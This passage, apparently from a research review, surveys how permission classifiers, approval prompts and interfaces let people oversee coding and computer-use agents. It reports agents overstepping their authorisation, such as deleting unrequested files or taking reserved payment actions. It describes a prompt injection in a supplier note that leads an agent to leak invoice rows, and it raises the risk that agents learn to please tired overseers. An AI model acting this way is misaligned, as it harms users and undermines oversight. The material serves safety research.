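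The classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so a user can write a limit there once and have it apply in later sessions. Limits stated in conversation are easier to lose. The classifier looks for them in the conversation at every check, but Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space and can remove the message that contained the limit. This is most likely in long sessions, where the agent may have been working alone for hours.

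### Adding one sentence about scope

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how more precise instructions affect permission checks. They gave 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Many of the tasks left unclear how far the agent's permission extended. The researchers recorded the actions the agents proposed, then had each product's checker review the same actions again with one sentence added to the user's request. In one task, the sentence limited deletion to files in the development area that were owned by a user called Alex and belonged to one part of the software.

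| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the added sentence | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas in Anthropic's comparison, removing the user's messages had reduced one kind and increased the other. A general request can make a checker more lenient, but a precise limit helps it tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

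The main reason for the improvement is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. More capable models did not make up for the missing rules. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code stronger checkers, the checkers missed slightly more of the out-of-scope actions.

The high miss rates come from tasks designed to be ambiguous, so they do not show how often these products fail in ordinary use. Claude Code's figures rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds with the original requests. That variation is too small to explain the improvement. But the added sentences were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key, and users would probably leave something out.

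Even with precise limits, a checker can recognise that the user has not authorised an action and still approve it. In one run with the added sentence, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. The reason it gave was usually that the effects were small or reversible.

The agents also behaved better when they had the added sentence from the start, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with the permission check switched off. When they removed only the statement of what the user consented to from the request, the share of runs with an overeager action rose from 0% to 17.1%. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested coding agents with underspecified instructions, 56–68% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

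When a user doesn't state a limit, therefore, the agent is more likely to overstep it and the checker is less likely to stop the agent. The checker tends to fail in the same situations as the agent, so it is a weaker safeguard than its average error rate suggests.

### What software can learn from the surroundings

Software can look up some of the missing context. Anthropic reports that the classifier now checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted repository, since the same upload can be routine in one case and a leak in another. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Organisations can list the servers they trust and the systems that need special care.

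The effects of a command can also depend on the files around it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a program. The command "make clean && make" does that in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. The paper's system runs the command in an isolated environment, reports what changed, and undoes the changes if a separate model rejects them. That model still needs the user's request, because deleting the same files may be the purpose of one task and do serious harm in another.

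Yang and colleagues measured how much this information helps. They showed nine models the same actions with and without the sentence about scope, using the same procedure throughout.

| Information available to the checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's actions | 58% | 9% |
| The above, plus what tools returned | 62% | 2% |
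| The above, plus facts such as each item's owner and status | 59% | 1% |

Extra information reduced misses only when the request stated the limit. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague matters only if the user wants to delete just their own files. Even when the user says "only my jobs", a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker must be able to look up the owner to apply that limit. With the original requests, the extra information still reduced wrongly blocked actions from 25% to 16%.

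This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that tool results made its classifier worse. But Anthropic added the agent's own prose along with them, and its real users probably stated their limits less precisely than Yang and colleagues' sentences did.

A software check can inspect an agent's surroundings to find out what exists, who owns it and what a command would change. It may also find signs of what the user intended in the past, such as a rule that protects a branch. But it cannot find a preference that the user has never acted on or recorded. For example, a branch untouched for a year may no longer be needed, or it may hold an experiment that its owner plans to resume next week.

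Some unstated wishes are common enough that default rules can cover them. For example, Claude Code's classifier normally blocks the agent from deleting important resources it did not create, unless the user has named them. Defaults work less well for personal priorities. Moving a calendar entry is ordinary and looks reversible, so a rule strict enough to protect the R. Patel entry would also block most of the rescheduling the user had asked for.

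### When one agent instructs another

An agent can give parts of a job to other agents, known as subagents. Suppose a user asks the main agent to "clean up old branches", and it tells a subagent to delete 14 named branches from the server. In the subagent's session, that instruction appears where the user's message normally would. It is specific enough to look like explicit consent, though the user never chose those branches.

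Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the main agent hands it to a subagent, while the user's request is still available for comparison. The classifier also checks the subagent's actions and final report. Separate Claude Code sessions can also message each other, but according to Anthropic, these messages never count as the user's consent and cannot answer an approval prompt.

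A user's limits can also be lost when one agent passes a task to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how each agent may pass on only a summary of the task, until the final action is no longer connected to what the user authorised. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 600 office tasks in which the user had clearly reserved some actions for later approval. One request was to prepare a batch of payments but not issue any.

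| How the agents were organised | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% |
| One level of supervising agents | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervising agents | 19.8% |

Groups of agents without a supervisor took reserved actions in only 0.7% of tasks, so the number of agents alone does not explain the increase. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handover. Extra levels mostly gave agents more chances to act after the limit was lost.

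Comparing each action with the user's original request was the most useful remedy. It reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models tested and lowered the share of tasks completed by 1.6 percentage points. Passing a list of permissions from agent to agent prevented all unauthorised actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the steps the job required because agents narrowed the permissions too much.

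Xu and colleagues recount a similar incident from July 2026, in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. They did not test coding agents.

### Harm in flagged sessions

The closest thing to evidence from everyday use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with automatic checking (2.4%). A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how serious any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious from a score of 7, which would cover deleting rows from a company's live database. Unrequested harm was more common with manual approval at every level of severity.

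Users chose manual approval or automatic checking themselves, so differences in their work could explain some or all of the gap. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work with manual approval, which would raise the rate of serious harm in that group even if both kinds of check were equally good. Automatic checking is also unavailable with some older models, so the manual sessions may have included less reliable agents. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use it.

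The results also depend on how much users wrote. A deletion counts as requested only if the user spelled it out, not if they hinted at it. People who expect to approve each step may give shorter instructions, so more of the harm in their sessions could count as unrequested. The grader could also easily miss harm that only the user would recognise. For example, if an agent moved R. Patel to Friday, the session would probably score close to zero.

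## Interface designs that gather context and keep attention

A software check can protect the R. Patel appointment only if the user has conveyed that it matters. Designers can gather such facts from users in several ways, including joint planning and questions during the work. But users also need to be attentive when they have a decision to make, and each extra question uses up some of that attention.

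### When an agent should ask

An agent should ask a question when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this rule into a procedure. The agent lists what the user might want, estimates how likely each possibility is, and finds the action that does best on average. For each question it could ask, it then imagines the possible answers and works out how much better it could act once it had them. It asks the best question if

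expected result with the answer − expected result of acting now > cost of the question

Suppose the agent can move a Thursday entry or leave it. If it leaves an entry it could have moved, the user loses 60 minutes of writing. Answering a question takes the user two minutes. The agent expects the user to lose 20 minutes if it wrongly moves an internal call and 600 minutes if it wrongly moves the R. Patel entry.

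| | An internal call | R. Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the entry has to stay | 5% | 10% |
| Average loss if the agent moves it | 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute | 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes |
| Average loss if the agent leaves it | 0.95 × 60 = 57 minutes | 0.9 × 60 = 54 minutes |
| Gain from a correct answer (the smaller loss) | 1 minute | 54 minutes |
| Is it worth two minutes? | No | Yes |

The stakes matter more than the agent's confidence. Even if the agent is 99% sure that the R. Patel appointment can be moved, it should ask, because moving it without asking would still lose six minutes on average. But if the agent assumes R. Patel is a colleague and expects a mistake to waste only 20 minutes, the expected loss at the same confidence is 0.2 minutes, and it won't ask. The rule works only if the agent suspects that something important might be at stake.

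Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons. However, the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question, and the real burden of a question varies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule that penalizes a user's reply only when it exceeds 50 words. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers the case where one person helps with several tasks. An agent that searches for the answer itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks.

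Agents are not yet good at choosing questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Telling an agent that it may ask freely has limited benefit. *LHAW* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got further with its tasks when told that the user was waiting to answer, but gained less from each question.

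### Clarifying questions and reflexive approval

People often want an agent to consult them. In Tang and colleagues' browser study, participants were frustrated when the agent chose between several valid options without asking. But answering questions may make people check the result less carefully.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, an assistant first asked two questions, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and then recommended a plan that followed their answers. For the other half, it asked nothing and picked those preferences at random. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement shown on the screen, such as a one-week deadline.

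| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and accepted more recommendations, both good and bad. They distinguished good recommendations from bad ones about as well as the other group did, with a gap in acceptance rates of 24 percentage points, compared with 22. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations fitted their preferences better. Their shorter review time is harder to justify, because most of the recommendations contained an error.

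The questions also seem to have drawn attention away from errors in the same part of the plan. People accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when a question had been about the flawed part and 43% when it had not. Better fit may again explain some of the difference, since the part without a question followed a random preference. If the effect carries over to agents, a user who has just told a scheduling agent "afternoons are best for R. Patel" may be less likely to notice that the agent has picked the wrong day.

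This supports the objection that more questions bring back reflexive approval, in which users say yes without thinking. In the R. Patel example, suppose the agent takes answers at face value and a careless user always says "fine, move it". If users are careless half the time, the average loss is still 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 minutes, so the gain from asking falls from 54 minutes to 24. If they are careless 86% of the time, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, the gain is about two minutes, which makes asking barely worthwhile.

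Users would probably do better than that when asked about their own calendar. Still, an agent should consider how each question reduces the attention users give the next one, and should prefer questions that users can't answer with a reflexive yes, such as "Which of these four entries has to stay on Thursday?"

### Planning before the work starts

In joint planning, the user sees the agent's intended steps and can change them before the agent acts. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the agent asks for clarification if the request is unclear, then lists its steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list directly or by sending a message. The system would suit browser tasks like Tang and colleagues'.

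The largest experiment provides little evidence that planning together produces better plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent on six tasks, including currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. Of the 121 people who could edit the agent's plans, 104 edited at least one. On a five-point scale, average plan quality was 3.8 without editing and between 3.6 and 3.7 with it. Editing improved one flawed plan but made all three perfect plans worse. It also increased mental demand and frustration.

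People were also poor at judging plans. Only 3–27% of participants, depending on the task and group, correctly distrusted the three flawed plans. Being able to edit a plan didn't improve that.

However, the researchers wrote the tasks and decided what counted as a good plan, so participants had no preferences of their own to add. The experiment tested whether people can proofread a plan. It didn't test what would be the main advantage of planning with a scheduling agent, which is that the user sees "Move R. Patel to Friday" and knows it is wrong. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that plans do prompt users to object when the work is their own.

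*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a smaller study in which 13 employees of a research lab repaired faulty plans drawn as linked boxes. Ten preferred to inspect and correct the whole plan before running it. Of their 178 messages, 169 told the agent what to do rather than just describing a problem, so planning produced a lot of instruction. But as the sessions went on, participants checked less and accepted results that looked plausible, while their trust in the planning tools grew.

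### Approval at chosen steps

Asking for approval only at some steps saves the user's attention. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that chooses those steps to minimise the user's time. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 35% of the time. If there is a mistake, a user who checks only at the end must search the whole history for it and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Checking more often avoids this, but each check takes time.

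In their experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with scheduled checks and 265 when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early but added 4.5% when it went wrong late.

Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had more reason to stay alert than they would with a reliable agent. The schedule also counts an error only as lost time, regardless of the harm it does. If moving calendar entries almost always works, the fastest schedule might let the agent email the hospital without a check. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.

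Commercial agents often match their safeguards to the risk of an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some tasks altogether. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for a simple yes or return control so the user can change the details or add context. Returning control is better suited to gathering context, because the user can write "not that one, it's my doctor" instead of just refusing. As for attention, Zhang and colleagues found that people felt more in control when the agent stopped only at detected risks, but there was no good evidence that they caught more leaks.

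### Approvals that show the consequence

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt shows only that action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw rows.

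In November 2026, the researchers proposed a prompt that shows the effect of the whole workflow. It quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and states that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows. The user can open the records behind that statement. Software generates the statement by tracking which files were used to make others, without relying on the agent's own account.

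In a test of the design, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
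| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, the adjusted fall of 7.9 points is compatible with a range from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The arrangement made no difference for violations that passed through several intermediate steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt.

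Arrangement could matter more outside the laboratory, where people are less willing to read a log. Several of the software practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up reading it because there was too much. On the other hand, real users see far fewer forbidden requests than these volunteers did, so they are more likely to stop reading the prompt altogether.

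The tracking software can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two agents, blocking reduced the number of malicious runs that caused a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the software detected 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, rather than 69. The design therefore makes good use of a limit the user has stated but doesn't get the user to state one, so the prompt can't quote a restriction that R. Patel must stay if the user never gave it.

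### Personal data at the moment of need

An agent that gathers more context can leak more of it. In the invoice example, the agent needed the raw rows for its work and then sent them on. One response is to ask for each item only when the task requires it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes this for browsing data, with each request explaining what data is needed and why, but doesn't test whether people then share less.

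People's willingness to share data depends on how it will be used. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises the answers that Wu and colleagues collected from 203 Americans, and notes that people would share the same kind of data, such as their location, with one app but not another. A single permission given at the start can't reflect these differences. But nearly all the participants also agreed to share something unnecessary, so asking at the right time doesn't guarantee a careful answer.

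*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a way to ask users for permission when it is needed without asking constantly. Its system, ConLeash, stores the limits of each permission and asks again only when an action would exceed them. Users can also write limits in their own words, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). In a study with 16 people, ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's requests based on earlier permissions, and 15 people preferred it to the alternative. Before the study, 13 participants had said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. With so few participants, the study is better evidence that people like the design than that it protects them.

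An agent can also reduce the risk by asking for the limit without asking for the reason. Suppose any health information the agent learns has a 1% chance of leaking, and a leak would be as bad for the user as losing 400 minutes. Answering "Who is R. Patel?" then takes two minutes and adds four minutes of expected harm. Answering "Does R. Patel have to stay on Thursday?" also takes two minutes and protects the appointment equally well, without the expected harm. This doesn't work when the agent needs the reason to do its job, for example to find another appointment with the right kind of doctor.

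### An editable display of the task's state

TaskVM, a system from October 2026, shows what should be true when the agent has finished, whereas a plan shows what the agent will try to do. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postponing a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking must not.

In TaskVM, the user sees the live applications beside a table with three columns: the values they want, the facts to preserve and what the screen currently shows. They can edit the first two while the agent works. A separate model checks new screenshots against the table, so the agent's own report isn't enough to mark the task as done. The interface marks which actions the user can undo, which they can only compensate for (by sending a correction, for instance) and which are final. In the calendar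 example, the user could enter "R. Patel, Thursday, 10:00" as a fact to preserve. Having a column for such facts prompts users to state limits, which an ordinary chat box does not do.

In an automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for the same model acting directly and 17 for a version that planned first. Those differences could be due to chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent. It had a clearer advantage in undoing changes, succeeding in four of six cases, while the other two agents succeeded in none of eight.

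The researchers also had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise recorded agent runs.

| | TaskVM | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control (out of 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Questions about the task's state answered correctly | 56 of 66 | 44 of 60 |
| People who used the undo function | 11 | 2 |
| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

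People felt more in control with TaskVM but were no more successful at correcting the task. Yang and colleagues take the equal success rates to mean that neither interface had easier tasks. But the score depended on what participants did, so the equal rates also provide no evidence that the display helped them act correctly. The difference in understanding is also uncertain, because only eight people answered questions about it with both interfaces. In Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules showed a similar gap between feeling in control and being protected.

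### The argument that agents erode their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, better prompts may not be enough. In their account, users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces more than they can read, so they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan to match what the agent will do. They argue that users also lose skills through lack of practice, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators.

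Training could then make the problem worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success, an agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would approve more often, but their approvals would be less useful as a check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

They propose six categories of remedy. The table pairs each with the most relevant evidence, some of it from the experiments on programmers and approval prompts.

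| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before they see the agent's | Similar steps have reduced overreliance on AI advice, but people tend to like them less |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Zhou and colleagues' scheduled checks saved time, but the study didn't show that people missed fewer errors |
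| Behavioural monitoring | An employer plants known errors to see whether the overseer catches them | Anthropic's planted commands exposed poor checking, but didn't test whether planting them improves it |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the work without AI | Programmers fixed more hidden defects after learning which ones they had missed |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but nobody tested breaks |
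| Role design | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it | Mitchell and colleagues argue from incentives and offer no experiment with agents |

The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for the remedies, and much of the evidence concerns professional skill. Many of the remedies suit an employer with several reviewers better than one person with a scheduling agent. Separating the roles could even do harm in the one-person case, because only the user knows who R. Patel is. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors amount to workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

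One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. This reply is reasonable for long technical tasks, but less so for managing a calendar, where people can usually see at a glance whether the agent did what they wanted.

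### Supervising outcomes instead of steps

The opposing view is that people shouldn't be checking individual steps. Yang and colleagues write that "humans govern tasks, while agents operate applications". Hossain and colleagues recommend that software handle the violations it can detect and send uncertain cases to people. On this view, a user who stops reading commands loses nothing important, because software checks them better. Anthropic's comparison of testers with its permission classifier supports this for plainly dangerous commands.

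Mitchell and colleagues object that people can't reliably catch errors by looking only at finished work. For example, code that passed its tests still had hidden defects. People can also learn the outcome too late, as when the hospital has already given away the Thursday slot. Zhou and colleagues' participants mostly disliked checking only at the end, even though their tasks had clear right answers.

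Which side is right therefore depends on whether the user can recognise a bad outcome and see it in time. For the week of meetings, the agent could show the user the whole rearranged calendar before it sends any messages. The user would make one decision about something they understand, while software checked the individual commands. For a large change to a program, a preview of the outcome would leave out most of what could be wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues' concern about fading skills fully applies.

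### The designs compared

| Design | Context it gathers | Attention it demands | Personal data it exposes | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | Goals and limits, before the work starts | A careful read at the start, with more mental effort | Whatever the user adds to the plan | 248 people in *Plan-Then-Execute*, but on tasks the researchers wrote |
| Clarifying questions | Answers to whatever the agent thinks to ask | Little for each question, but people then review the result less | Little if the agent asks for limits, more if it asks for reasons | 180 people in Zheng and colleagues' study, with recommendations instead of actions |
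| Approval at chosen steps | Corrections, if the user spots a problem | A few short checks | Nothing new | 48 people in Zhou and colleagues' study, with a simulated agent and frequent errors |
| Approvals that show the consequence | Nothing new, but it reminds users of limits they have stated | About half a minute per decision | The tracking software records what the agent reads and sends | 80 people in Hossain and colleagues' study, with 20 per prompt |
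| Data requests at the moment of need | Permissions and limits for particular data | A prompt for each new use | Only what the task needs, if users refuse the rest | 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks*, plus imagined choices by 203 people |
| Editable display of the task's state | Goals and facts to preserve, at any time | Reading a detailed display | Everything on the screens that the models read | 37 people in Yang and colleagues' study, with recorded agent runs |
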